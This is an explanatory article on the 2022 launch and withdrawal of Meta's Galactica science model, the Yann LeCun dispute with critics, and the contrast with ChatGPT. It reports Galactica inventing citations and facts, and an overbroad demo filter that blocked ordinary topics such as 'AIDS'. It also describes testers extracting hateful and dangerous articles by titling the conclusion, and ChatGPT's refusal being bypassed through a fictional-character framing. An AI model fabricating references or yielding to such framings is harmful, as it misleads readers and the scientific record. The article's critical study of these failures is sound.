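# The withdrawal of Meta's Galactica science model in November 2022, and the dispute between Yann LeCun and its critics

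## Galactica and its public launch, 15 November 2022

Galactica was a large language model, a program that generates text, which Meta built for scientists and opened to the public on 15 November 2022. Meta took the public demo offline two days later, after researchers and journalists had used it to produce false material that looked like real science. Critics called the launch irresponsible, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the critics. They disagreed about whether a company should offer the public a model that it knows will sometimes write falsehoods, and about who is responsible for what people do with it. All of this happened in the two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) noted.

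The model came from Meta AI, the research arm of the company that owns Facebook. Within it, the work fell to Papers with Code, a group best known for a website that pairs machine-learning papers with their software; ActuIA, a French AI news site, describes it as an autonomous team. LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, promoted and defended Galactica, but he is not one of the nine authors of the paper that describes it. (The Next Web, a technology news site, wrongly called him the person responsible for its creation.)

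### How a language model writes

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Its makers train it to predict the next piece of text. The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or single characters. In training, the network takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability in future. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again. The probability of a whole passage is a product, in which each x is a token and the bar means "given":

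P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Nothing in this formula refers to the world outside the text. Where the training text repeats a fact many times, the most likely continuation is usually true, which is why such models get so much right. Where the text mentions a fact once or never, the most likely continuation will still have the right form, whether or not it is true. *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality*, an article by JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues for Wikipedia's community newspaper, gives the example of a prompt that begins "The reason Richard Nixon decided to invade Canada is because". A language model will continue by explaining the invasion. False content that a model states as fact is usually called hallucination, or more plainly fabrication.

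### What Meta built

Galactica was partly a test of whether better training text could fix this. In *Galactica*, the paper that Meta published with the demo, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) start from the volume of scientific research. In May 2022, researchers submitted an average of 516 papers a day to the preprint server arXiv alone. Taylor and colleagues argue that search engines only point to documents, so people still have to write the reviews and encyclopedia entries that organize the contents. They propose storing the knowledge in the weights of a single neural network, which a scientist could ask directly for a literature review or lecture notes.

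"Galactica: A Large Language Model for Science" acknowledged that weights store knowledge less reliably than documents do, because models "may blend information together". Meta's researchers hoped that storing knowledge in weights might let a network connect findings that no single document puts side by side. They also acknowledged a strong case for retrieval, in which a model looks up documents as it writes, but left that for later work.

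Galactica's training text, or corpus, contained 106 billion tokens, which was small for the time. The corpora of GPT-3 and PaLM, general models from OpenAI and Google, had 300 billion or more. Papers made up 83% of Galactica's corpus. The rest was mostly scientific code, reference works such as Wikipedia and open textbooks, and databases of molecules and proteins, with 1% from heavily filtered web pages. The team dropped journals with a low citation rate and entire fields, including psychology, economics and history, from one of its largest sources. News reports repeated the figure of 48 million papers, but the corpus held only the abstracts of about 40 million of them, so the model was not trained on the full methods or results of most papers.

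Meta trained five versions of Galactica, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. Each was trained on 450 billion tokens, or a little more than four passes through the corpus. Earlier research had suggested that such repetition is harmful, but Taylor and colleagues found that predictions kept improving through four passes. The largest version began to overfit (memorise at the expense of general skill) only at the start of the fifth.

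They did not follow this with instruction tuning, the further training on examples or human ratings of good answers that turns a base model into an assistant. They mixed some task prompts into the main training, such as exam questions with answers and passages with summaries, but these made up only 0.3% of the tokens. The public therefore got something close to a raw text predictor, with no later training in refusing requests or admitting ignorance.

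### A citation, token by token

Galactica's team rewrote every citation in the training text as an opening marker, the cited paper's title, the first author's surname and a closing marker, in that order. To get a reference, a user typed a sentence, ended it with the opening marker and let the model continue.

Suppose the sentence mentions ResNet, a well-known network for recognising images. The right continuation is "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition, He". Assume for simplicity that each word is one token. The model first assigns a probability to every word that could start a title and picks "Deep". Given "Deep", it picks "Residual", and so on through the surname and the closing marker. Machine-learning papers cite the ResNet paper so often that the correct word has a probability close to 1 at each step.

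Now suppose the sentence names a method whose paper the corpus cites only once. The network has little trace of that title, but it has processed millions of others, so it still has good probabilities for the words that a title on the subject would contain. It generates a title from these probabilities, along with a surname that suits the field. No step compares the result with a list of existing papers, so the network can produce a title that belongs to no paper even when it is working normally.

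In an appendix, Taylor and colleagues measured how often this happened. They gave a version with 6.7 billion parameters the names of 1,705 machine-learning methods and asked for the paper that introduced each, then sorted the answers by how often the corpus cites that paper. Some of the results:

| Citations in the corpus | Right paper | Wrong paper | Invented title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 31.7% | 54.5% |
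| 10 to 24 | 43.0% | 41.2% | 15.8% |
| 50 to 99 | 64.8% | 25.3% | 9.9% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 21.4% | 0.0% |

Galactica invented titles more often for papers that introduced datasets, but the rate again fell as citations rose, from 62.5% for papers cited once to 6.1% for those cited 500 times or more. The team also tried identifying papers by codes instead of titles. This cut invented citations to 3.5% for methods cited once, but only 1.8% of the answers were right and nearly all the rest gave the wrong paper. The team kept titles, which produced more correct citations, and accepted the greater risk of fabrication.

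These rates are for a mid-sized version. Taylor and colleagues say that invented titles are more common in smaller models, so the largest, with 120 billion parameters, probably produced fewer, but they give no figure for it. They do report its accuracy on three sets of citations. It named the right paper for 51.9% of 644 machine-learning concepts and for 69.1% of 110 concepts from other fields. In the hardest test, it had to fill in the reference at 1,869 places where a real paper cites another. It matched the original author's choice in 36.6% of them, about 684. The other 63% does not measure how often the model invented papers, because a miss can be a real paper and even a sensible one to cite.

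Galactica easily beat the search systems that the team built for comparison on all three sets. The best of those systems scored 30.9%, 17.3% and 8.2%. But Galactica could cite papers that did not exist, whereas a search system can only pick from an index of existing papers. A search system can still return the wrong paper, but a reader will discover the mistake on opening it.

### What the tests covered

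The rest of the results were strong for 2022. The largest version correctly wrote out 68.2% of 434 named equations, against 49.0% for the latest GPT-3. On MATH, a collection of hard mathematics problems, it scored 20.4%, against 8.8% for PaLM, a model more than four times its size. Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text, had already scored 33.6% on MATH, and later models have far exceeded both of Galactica's scores. Taylor and colleagues also concede that they had not separated the effect of the scientific corpus from that of the task prompts they mixed into it.

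Galactica outscored GPT-3 on three scientific tasks but got most of the answers wrong in each. It completed 43.1% of a set of chemical reactions correctly, assigned 29.4% of minerals to the right group and placed 24.2% of galaxy clusters in the right constellation. Users would have received the wrong answers in the same confident prose as the right ones.

The safety tests dealt mainly with prejudice and abuse. One of them, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model rates the more stereotyped sentence in a pair as more likely; an unbiased model would score 50%. Galactica scored 60.5%, GPT-3 67.2% and OPT, an earlier general model from Meta, 69.5%, although Galactica did worse than both on stereotypes about age. To test toxicity, the team had the model write 20-token continuations of 5,000 prompts, and a classifier rated them as much less toxic than those of other models. This is good evidence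 about stray abuse in short snippets, but weak evidence about how the model responds to requests for a whole article in favour of something harmful, which testers soon made.

The evidence on Galactica's truthfulness was more limited and less favorable. TruthfulQA uses 817 questions on subjects such as health and law to test whether models repeat common human falsehoods. The largest version of Galactica chose the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT. Taylor and colleagues called the absolute level low. Because they had chosen their corpus so carefully, they inferred that bad data alone could not explain why language models do poorly on this test. An appendix covering 57 general tasks includes another relevant score, which is not discussed. Galactica scored 41.3%, no better than guessing, on "Known Unknowns", which tests whether a model can tell that a question has no known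 answer.

None of this tested complete articles, which would be the most visible thing the demo offered. The appendix prints three samples (an encyclopedia entry, a literature survey and some lecture notes) with no check on their accuracy. The survey credits multi-task learning to "Caruana, 2017", but Rich Caruana's article on the subject appeared in 1997. The team listed "Verification" as future work and wrote that, before anyone builds such models into finished products, "we need assurances that their generations are correct and factual".

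### What the public was told

The announcement was much less guarded. Papers with Code's launch tweet, reproduced by The Next Web, said Galactica could "summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles, write scientific code", among other things. The Decoder's *Galactica is an open source language model for scientific progress* reported that the team's suggested uses included literature reviews, lecture notes and answers to scientific questions with citations. LeCun went further the same day, tweeting that when a user typed in a text, Galactica "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything" (quoted in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism*, 2022). Of the features he promised, relevant references had the least support in the team's own measurements.

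Meta published blunt warnings about Galactica's output. The demo displayed "WARNING: Outputs may be unreliable! Language Models are prone to hallucinate text" beneath every text it produced, according to AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science*. The News International's *Critics reject Meta-trained AI made to make scientific research easier* mentions another warning, in capital letters, about following a language model's advice. Meta also stated on the site that there were "no guarantees for truthful or reliable output", as TechTalks' *Three key takeaways from Meta's Galactica AI* (2022) reported. It added that the model did best on well-cited concepts and could write text that looked authentic but was wrong, which is consistent with the citation table above. Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, later counted four disclaimers about hallucination on the demo,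 in a comment that Willison (2023) reprinted.

Meta did warn that Galactica could produce false statements, but whether it made this clear enough is harder to settle. TechTalks gave the company credit for the warnings but judged that loose talk of a model that could "reason about scientific knowledge" had overshadowed them. JPxG and colleagues reported that the site's main caveat was at the bottom of a long page of praise. Even with better placement, a warning that any sentence might be false would have left readers to check every sentence, and Meta was offering Galactica to people who already had too much to read.

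The documentation released with the weights, which anyone could download under a non-commercial licence, was more cautious. In the model card, a standard description of a model and its proper uses, the developers wrote that Galactica was "often prone to hallucination" and that training on good academic text did not prevent this, least of all for rarely cited ideas. They named researchers who study language models as its main intended users and cautioned against using it in production without safeguards; Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* page still carries the text. The demo had no such limit on its audience, and for two days anyone could type anything into it.

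## What testers found and how LeCun answered, 15 to 18 November 2022

People began posting Galactica's output on Twitter within hours of the launch. Many had chosen subjects they knew well and typed in what the demo asked for, such as the title of an encyclopedia article. Others asked for absurd or hateful articles to see whether the model would write them. One of LeCun's main defences was that critics were not using the tool for its purpose, which fits the absurd and hateful requests much better than the ordinary ones.

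### Ordinary requests

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made one of the most careful checks. In *Experiment with GALACTICA* (2022), he printed two articles he had asked Galactica to write on launch day and listed what was right and wrong in each.

He first asked for a wiki article on an experiment to determine the gravitational constant, the number that sets the strength of gravity. Galactica instead produced an article on Gravity Probe B, a NASA satellite that tested general relativity, and included a note telling readers not to confuse the satellite with Gravity Probe B. The article correctly named Leonard Schiff as the physicist who proposed the experiment, but described him as a graduate student in 1960, when he had held a doctorate since 1937. It also described an earlier probe as cancelled by NASA in 1966, but that probe flew in 1976.

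The second article, on the transit of Venus across the Sun, opened with a correct definition. It then gave 1882 as the last known transit, just above the words "Transit of Venus 2004". It also listed dozens of transits in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, many in consecutive years, although no century has more than two. Next-token prediction often goes wrong in this way because, after a long run of dates, the most likely continuation is another date.

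Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, also asked about things he knew. He asked one question about estimating a realistic 3D avatar of a clothed person from a single image or video. AI Business reported that Galactica offered a nonexistent paper and software repository, which it credited to Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta. In another test, Galactica produced an abstract for an imaginary paper by Thiemo Alldieck, a real researcher at Google. "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative," Black wrote.

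A CNET reporter asked Galactica for lecture notes on bone biology and judged that anyone who relied on them would have failed a science degree. Many of the references looked invented. JPxG and colleagues requested an article about their own Wikipedia newspaper and got one with the false claim that it had started out in print. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, considered 85% of a Galactica biography of him false. In *A Few Words About Bullshit*, Marcus also published examples from his friend Andrew Sundstrom, calling them "pitch perfect and utterly bogus imitations of science and math".

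Some of the output was fine. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog posted an unedited Galactica article on word embeddings in the comments under *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work*. The article correctly explains word embeddings, a standard way of representing words as lists of numbers, and names two of the best-known methods. Machine-learning papers cite those methods constantly, so Meta's own citation figures gave reason to expect good results on this topic. A scholar who tried her own research topic wrote on her blog, jill/txt, that she found the text clichéd but could not call it wrong.

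Tristan Greene, a journalist who tested the demo for The Next Web, exaggerated when he called everything it wrote "demonstrably wrong". But the good articles and the bad ones read alike. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) noted that catching a wrong date or animal name took deep knowledge of the subject, which people who look up an encyclopedia article usually lack.

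### Absurd and hateful requests

David Chapman, who has a doctorate in AI from MIT, drew early attention to an article Galactica had written on the history of bears in space. In a passage that Gelman reprinted, MIT Technology Review reported that Galactica wrote about space bears as readily as about protein complexes or the speed of light. The blog AI Weirdness prompted Galactica with a sentence about the number of giraffes that had flown on lunar missions, and judged the model unhelpful.

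Greene obtained research papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass, wiki entries on the benefits of suicide and of being white, an article in favour of antisemitism, and instructions for making napalm in a bathtub, which he said were incorrect. The text about glass mixed real terms with nonsense, recommending glass as a source of "dietary silicon", a real nutrient, and saying it would help Greene lose weight. JPxG and colleagues describe a review article that cited studies in which pigs gained weight from eating glass.

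All these prompts had the conclusion in the title, and Meta had not trained the model to refuse. The outputs are therefore good evidence that a user who wanted a scholarly-looking case for something vile could get one by typing a title, but they reveal little about how often Galactica erred on ordinary questions.

Meta had put a content filter on the demo. Vice reported that Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, got no results for queries such as "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS". The refusal message asked the user to "keep in mind this is a scientific language model". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, read the message aloud in *Stochastic Parrot Galactica*, an episode of their podcast about AI hype (Bender and Hanna, 2022). Hanna expected such a filter to block much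 of social science, and Bender pointed out that even a narrow definition of science includes research on AIDS. A filter that blocked "AIDS" but allowed "the benefits of antisemitism" was probably matching words, largely regardless of what the user wanted.

### False papers in the literature

Black argued that because Galactica's errors were hard to see, its text would "slip into real scientific submissions". It would be difficult to detect there and would influence how people think. He expected other authors to copy its false references into real papers, giving researchers such as Pumarola and Alldieck citations for work they never did. He called this an era of "deep scientific fakes" and thought warnings would not prevent it, because nobody could recall the text once it was out. That is a reasonable point about the demo, which showed its warning under each output on the web page, so anyone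 who copied an article could leave the warning behind.

According to The Decoder, LeCun tweeted that "real articles will contain new and interesting science", including articles written with Galactica's help. When Greene worried that the model's papers would fool well-meaning journalists and academics, LeCun accused him of assuming these people were incompetent and wrote that their "literal job" was to seek the truth and avoid being fooled.

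This is a fair answer to the idea that careful scientists would publish inventions without reading them. But it leaves out authors who are in a hurry or care more about publishing than about their findings, and only some of them would have to do this for Black's prediction to come true. Simon Greenhill, a professor quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, called Galactica "a great service to paper mills", the businesses that sell fraudulent papers. The model had been public for two days, and neither side had data on what such people would do with it.

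### Keyboards, brakes and driver assistance

Grady Booch, a software engineer who helped create UML, a standard notation for designing programs, called Galactica "little more than statistical nonsense at scale". LeCun replied "Oh come on Grady!" in a tweet that Bender read out on the podcast. He asked whether a predictive keyboard was "dangerous and unethical", and asked the same about GitHub Copilot, which suggests computer code, and automatic emergency brakes, which do not drive the car by themselves.

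He had already made a similar comparison as the first criticism came in: "This tool is to paper writing as driving assistance is to driving." He added that it would not write papers automatically but would greatly reduce the mental effort of writing them. This was a retreat from his launch tweet, in which he had promised whole papers. In a later comment on Gelman's blog, he called it a "super predictive keyboard" that suggests what an author is likely to type next.

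Decent evidence supported a tool of that kind. An author who wants a reference mid-sentence can look up each suggestion, and Taylor and colleagues had shown that Galactica predicted citations better than the search systems they compared it with. But the demo asked for a title and returned an article. LeCun complained to Davis that the quick trials on Twitter did not use the tool as intended. Davis answered that if its creators did not want people to submit titles for wikis, "the demo on the home page should not invite them to".

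The comparisons have other weak points. A phone keyboard offers one word at a time, and Bender observed that the user looks at each one. Hanna said regulators can test whether emergency brakes work. The nearest equivalent for Galactica would have been a study of people writing with it, and Bender asked LeCun whether Meta had run one. She wanted to know whether an author writing in a second language, tired and close to a deadline, could tell if the suggested text matched what they meant. Taylor and colleagues report no such study, so no measurements supported LeCun's claim about reduced effort.

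### A flood of misinformation

Marcus wrote that Galactica fabricates "just like every other large language model I have seen". He opened his post with a remark by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter about good food blended so thoroughly with dog excrement that nobody can tell which is which. On this view, the errors spoil the true parts too, because a reader who cannot tell them apart has to check everything. Marcus warned that Galactica would be the "tipping point in a gigantic increase in the flow of misinformation" if nobody stopped it.

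How much the blending matters depends on how hard it is to check. A reader can search for a paper's title in a few seconds, but going through the Gravity Probe article line by line took someone with Davis's knowledge. The Decoder objected that if every language model fabricates, stopping one achieves little, because researchers would turn to general models instead, which might be less accurate than Galactica.

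LeCun did not expect a flood of disinformation. If language models could so easily fill the world with it, he wrote on 21 November, "it would have happened already". He said bots that spread misinformation had so far been "little more than an annoyance". The Decoder also noted that the glut of fake news people had predicted from GPT-3 did not seem to have arrived, although OpenAI had released that model in stages and added safeguards. Hanna found LeCun's view of misinformation absurd and pointed to the 2016 US election and the genocide in Myanmar. Those cases show that false material on social media can do great harm, but not that language models would add much to that harm, which was the point in dispute. LeCun's evidence was also weak, because it came from a period when few people used such models.

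### The wrong kind of tool

Bender's objection would apply even if Galactica had made fewer mistakes. She wrote that language models have no access to truth or to any information beyond "the distribution of word forms in their training data". She accused Meta of mistaking the form of research for its content, and argued that generating more text that looks like papers does not help anyone keep up with research. She also disliked the word "hallucinate" because it suggests that the program perceives things.

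The Decoder recounted a related argument that she and Chirag Shah, a colleague who studies information retrieval, had made in March 2022 about Google's plans for search. They argued that people looking for information are often still working out what they need, so a search system should give them several ways to explore and make sense of what exists. A single generated answer takes that work away from them. Hanna added the example of a model writing a quantitative sociology paper with a table of statistical results. The researcher would have to replace every number because none came from data, so Hanna asked, "Why don't I just start from scratch?"

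The description of the mechanism is accurate, but it does not establish how useful the output is. One commenter on Gelman's blog asked why a mere generator of nonsense would do well on multiple-choice questions and mathematics, and complained that nobody was engaging with the results in Meta's paper. Bender did look at the results, and thought it strange to build a system that makes things up and then count how often it is right. But for many purposes, users need to know how often it is right. The argument she and Shah make about search is stronger, because a list of documents at least shows readers where a claim comes from.

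Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington who studies how information spreads, objected to the way Meta presented the model. He wrote that it "pretends to be a portal to knowledge" when "it's just a random bullshit generator". The word "random" was unfair, because the model often got things right, but his complaint about presentation was well founded. The website had presented Galactica as a new way to reach and "manipulate what we know about the universe", but Meta's spokesperson told CNET that it "is not a source of truth".

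### Offensive articles and LeCun's appeal to Section 6

On 18 November LeCun responded to criticism of the hateful and harmful articles by asking how Galactica would make malicious people more harmful. They would have to get around its filters, he wrote, and "how is that easier than just writing toxic stuff?" Bender answered that Galactica could produce such text at scale and in a scientific tone. Greene similarly imagined someone pressing the "generate" button a hundred times. LeCun later wrote on Gelman's blog that complaining about the crushed glass and antisemitism examples was like calling for a ban on kitchen knives because people can stab each other with them. Gelman replied that if Meta wanted the public to find weaknesses, these prompts looked like a legitimate way to do so. Gelman did not claim to know whether the harms would outweigh the benefits.

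LeCun also accused Greene of pulling his tweet "out of thin air" and said he obviously had not read the paper, particularly Section 6, "Toxicity and Bias". That section does show that Meta tested for prejudice, and its results contradict the claim that Galactica was more prejudiced overall than its rivals. Besides the paper's best-known tests, of stereotypes and short toxic snippets, it includes StereoSet, which measures stereotypes about profession, gender, religion and race. An unbiased model would score 50 on StereoSet's stereotype measure. Galactica scored 56.2, OPT 59.9 and GPT-3 60.8.

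Galactica had a better average than other models, but it still did poorly in some categories and produced prejudiced outputs. In CrowS-Pairs, the test of paired sentences, it favoured the more stereotyped sentence about religion 67.6% of the time. For sexual orientation the figure was 77.4%, the worst of its nine categories and slightly worse than GPT-3's 76.2%. These two categories are the closest to the complaint of Greene, who had obtained articles against Jews and gay people. Gizmodo reported another output, which falsely stated that Black people "don't have a language of their own".

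No test in Section 6 required Galactica to write a whole article supporting a harmful claim. The toxicity test checked for abusive language, which a calm paper on the health benefits of crushed glass may not contain. TruthfulQA was multiple choice, so it could not detect an invented reference, and Galactica had done poorly on it anyway. The section LeCun cited supported his critics on the complaint that Black, Davis and Marcus cared about most.

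### Dangerous knowledge

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was worried that accurate answers could be misused. He told CNET that Galactica was at an early stage, but that a more advanced model with its knowledge of chemistry and virology might help malicious users make chemical weapons or bombs. He urged Meta to add filters to prevent such misuse and said researchers should test their models for these hazards before release. He also said Meta's AI division had no safety team, unlike DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

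The other critics would have preferred a more accurate Galactica, but Hendrycks thought accuracy in some subjects was dangerous. By that reasoning, the errors in Greene's napalm instructions made them less dangerous. The model was still weak at chemistry. Given a compound's structure as a string of characters, the largest version produced the correct systematic name 39.2% of the time. But Taylor and colleagues had trained it on only 2 million of the 110 million compounds in their source database, and they expected much better results from training on more. LeCun's assurance that scientists would catch mistakes did not address the danger of a more accurate model.

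## The withdrawal, ChatGPT and the argument over release, November 2022 to 2023

### Two tweets on 17 November

Meta took the Galactica demo offline early on Thursday 17 November, Vice reported. At 15:05 UTC, Papers with Code thanked people on Twitter for trying the model and wrote that it had "paused the demo for now". The models themselves, it added, were still available to researchers. LeCun shared this notice at 17:20 with a comment of his own: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" (Twitter encodes the time of a post in its identification number, and a forum for users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, preserved both numbers.)

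The Galactica demo opened on November 15 and closed on November 17, so it ran for about two days but on three calendar dates. Some accounts say it was online for two days and others say three. TechTalks wrongly reported that it closed three days after its release.

Meta closed only the web demo, and anyone could still download the model, as The Conversation pointed out that month. If Galactica was as dangerous as Black and Marcus feared, the closure did little to stop the people they had most reason to fear. A paper mill could run the model on its own machines, without the content filter Meta had put on the website. The closure did stop casual use. At two bytes per parameter, the largest version needs about 240 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, although the smallest would run on a laptop.

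The same fact weakens the complaint that critics had deprived science of a useful tool. Researchers with the skill and hardware to run the model could still use it, but other researchers and people who wanted to experiment casually could not. A commenter on Gelman's blog argued that a web demo is the ideal place for outsiders to try different prompts and discover uses the developers had not thought of. Losing the demo did matter, but less than losing the model would have.

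### The charge of misuse

"Casually misusing it" fairly describes asking for a history of bears in space, but not the requests that Davis and Black made. It doesn't describe the Lean user's request either. That user entered "Liquid Tensor Experiment", the name of a well-known project to check a difficult proof by computer, and got an encyclopedia entry about an Xbox game.

LeCun's account of the demo's purpose also weakens the charge that critics abused the model. In the comments under *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism*, he wrote that Meta had put the demo online so that people could "try it out, find weaknesses, and give feedback". When Gelman asked how that differed from abusing the model, LeCun answered that a normal criticism of a tool, used for its intended purpose, would be that it was too inefficient or took too long to learn. By that standard, the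 invented references are grounds for serious criticism, though the results of strange prompts carry little weight.

LeCun also linked approvingly to a post addressed to Marcus, whose author suggested that the demo was gone because people like Marcus "abused the model and misrepresented it", and added that "this is why we can't have nice things". Gelman found this ridiculous, because Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, had made the decision, and Marcus did not work there. He also wondered what LeCun wanted instead, since the post seemed to imply that critics should keep quiet so that Meta would not take its demos away. He thought the official notice made much more sense than LeCun did.

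Gelman said he would like Meta to put the demo back and acknowledged that anybody can have a bad day. He thought LeCun was disagreeing with his critics rather than attacking them. LeCun called some of the criticism informative, but said he had felt compelled to defend his colleagues because other critics had in effect accused them of bad intentions or unethical conduct.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, was more sympathetic to Meta. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (2022), he supported the team's technical work, praised its quick response, and asked for "less vitriol" towards people doing their best. But he agreed that Meta had released the demo too soon. He would have preferred limited-access trials first, in which outsiders could test whether the model was useful and Meta could look for ways to reduce harm. He saw both exciting uses and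 a risk of large-scale fakery, and said he did not yet know which would be greater.

### Why the demo ended

LeCun told Gelman that the Papers with Code team had been so distraught at the reaction that "*they* decided to take down the demo". He said that public relations, marketing and the management of Meta's research lab had no part in the decision. In January 2023 he added that the team had acted to protect its mental health, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT "not particularly innovative"*. If he was right, criticism did lead the team to take the demo down, though that does not mean the critics did anything wrong. Gelman replied that if the decision was the team's, it seemed unfair to blame the critics for it.

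Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, gave a different motive a year after the launch, telling VentureBeat that Meta had withdrawn the demo "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". She said Meta had "probably misjudged" what people would expect and had published no guide to responsible use. Her account is much closer to the critics' view than LeCun's tweets were, although the two motives are compatible.

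Other parts of her account do not hold up as well. She described "a low-key release" in which Meta put the model on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and a researcher tweeted about it. She left out the public website, the launch tweet inviting people to explore it, and LeCun's promise of whole papers with relevant references. These claims were not modest, though the release may have been low-key for a consumer product. She also said that nobody had intended people to use Galactica to write their papers, although LeCun had promoted it for that purpose.

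Pineau's claim that Galactica fabricated less than other models because of its scientific training goes beyond the published evidence. Galactica's lead over OPT on TruthfulQA gives the claim some support, but that test covers only common misconceptions, and the citation tests compared Galactica with search systems, not with other language models. Meta published no comparison of how often different models invent things, so readers could not tell from the paper whether Pineau was right.

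Ross Taylor, who led the research, was more critical of the launch. In a comment from November 2023 that Willison reprinted, he said eight people had done the work, roughly a tenth of the number on other language-model teams at the time. He said the team was "overstretched and lost situational awareness", and released a "demo of a base model without checks". The team had wanted a demo partly to learn what scientists would ask, since their questions would be useful for instruction tuning. But journalists asked about things outside the model's domain. Taylor said the team had given them "a free goal" and "should have known better".

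Taylor gave more detail in a 2024 interview with the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*. He said language models were not a priority at Meta in 2022, and his team wanted to be first, ahead of a much larger group at OpenAI. They knew a demo might be premature and people might not be ready for one, "especially with the Meta branding", but it would quickly bring in a lot of prompts. This sounds more like a deliberate gamble than a lapse of attention, though both could be true if the team chose the risk and then had too few people to manage it. Taylor also said they had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, to provide a "co-pilot for writing papers". This supports LeCun's later description of Galactica as a writing aid and contradicts Pineau's statement about its purpose.

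Taylor gave Lambert a technical reason for some of the false references as well. For the demo, the team had turned up the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than the likeliest token. If the model gives token i a probability pᵢ, then at temperature T it picks that token with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is pᵢ, and as T approaches zero the model always picks the most likely token. The demo ran at T = 0.7. Suppose three words could start a title and the model gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At 0.7 these become about 69%, 26% and 5%, so the model picks one of the less likely words almost a third of the time. Readers like this variety in prose, but a citation usually has one right answer, and a wrong word early on can lead to a different title. The demo's references were therefore probably less accurate than those Meta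 scored in its paper. A lower temperature would have helped most with well-known papers, because for obscure ones even the most likely title may be invented.

Taylor does not explain in either of his accounts who closed the demo or why. He told Lambert he was not sure he could discuss it, and that people would be shocked if they knew "the true reasons". LeCun's account is the most specific on record, but this remark from the project's leader suggests it is incomplete.

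### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, thirteen days after Meta closed the Galactica demo. ChatGPT had the same basic weakness as Galactica. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* (2022), an article from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, reported that ChatGPT "freely mingled facts with nonsense". ChatGPT refused to explain how to break into a house, but gave instructions when a tester had a character in a story ask the question. A tester also got it to write a program that rated white, male scientists above all others. Yet a million people signed up within about a week, and OpenAI kept it online.

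One clear difference was in training. Galactica was close to a raw text predictor, whereas OpenAI built ChatGPT by training a model from its GPT-3.5 series further, as its launch post described (OpenAI, 2022). People first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model on them. Others ranked alternative answers to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. OpenAI then adjusted the chatbot's weights to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

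There is good evidence that this training, together with a separate filter, made it harder to get hateful text from ChatGPT. Marcus, a critic of ChatGPT, wrote in *Inside the Heart of ChatGPT's Darkness* that it often refused simple requests for antisemitism, which Galactica would produce with "almost no effort on the part of the user". He considered the safeguards superficial. A software engineer, Shawn Oakley, had used more elaborate prompts to get vaccine misinformation from ChatGPT, including fake studies. But even superficial safeguards would have prevented many of the examples that embarrassed Meta, because a user who typed in a title and got a refusal would have had no offensive output to post.

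The evidence that training solved fabrication is much weaker, and OpenAI did not claim that it had. It reported substantial reductions in untruthful output, using the example of a question about Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. ChatGPT answered that he had died in 1506, while InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, described how excited he was to be there. InstructGPT had also been trained with RLHF, so human feedback alone did not guarantee the better answer. OpenAI said the problem was hard to fix because its reinforcement learning had no "source of truth" to check answers against, and because training for caution made the model decline questions it could answer. Training on human-written examples can also teach a model to state things confidently whether or not it has any basis for them, if a trainer writes down a fact the model has not learned.

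The reception also depended on what people used each model for. People showed off ChatGPT's jokes, raps, stories and computer code. The jokes, raps and stories didn't need to be true, and programmers could test the code by running it. Galactica's users wanted scientific knowledge, where plausible errors are worst. ChatGPT met similar complaints when people used it where accuracy mattered. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT because its moderators could not keep up with the volume of misleading ones. This is the best evidence that the setting, and not just the model, shaped the reception.

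Both companies warned users about errors, so candour alone cannot explain the difference. OpenAI put "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" at the top of its list of limitations, and Meta put a warning on the demo itself. But the companies made very different promises. OpenAI offered a conversation partner that could answer follow-up questions and admit mistakes. It asked users to report bad outputs and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. Meta offered access to scientific knowledge and then warned people not to rely on it, a combination Bender mocked in a tweet that The Algorithmic Bridge reprinted. In his "Happy?" remark, LeCun also told people who had found faults that they had been misusing the demo, whereas OpenAI offered to reward such people.

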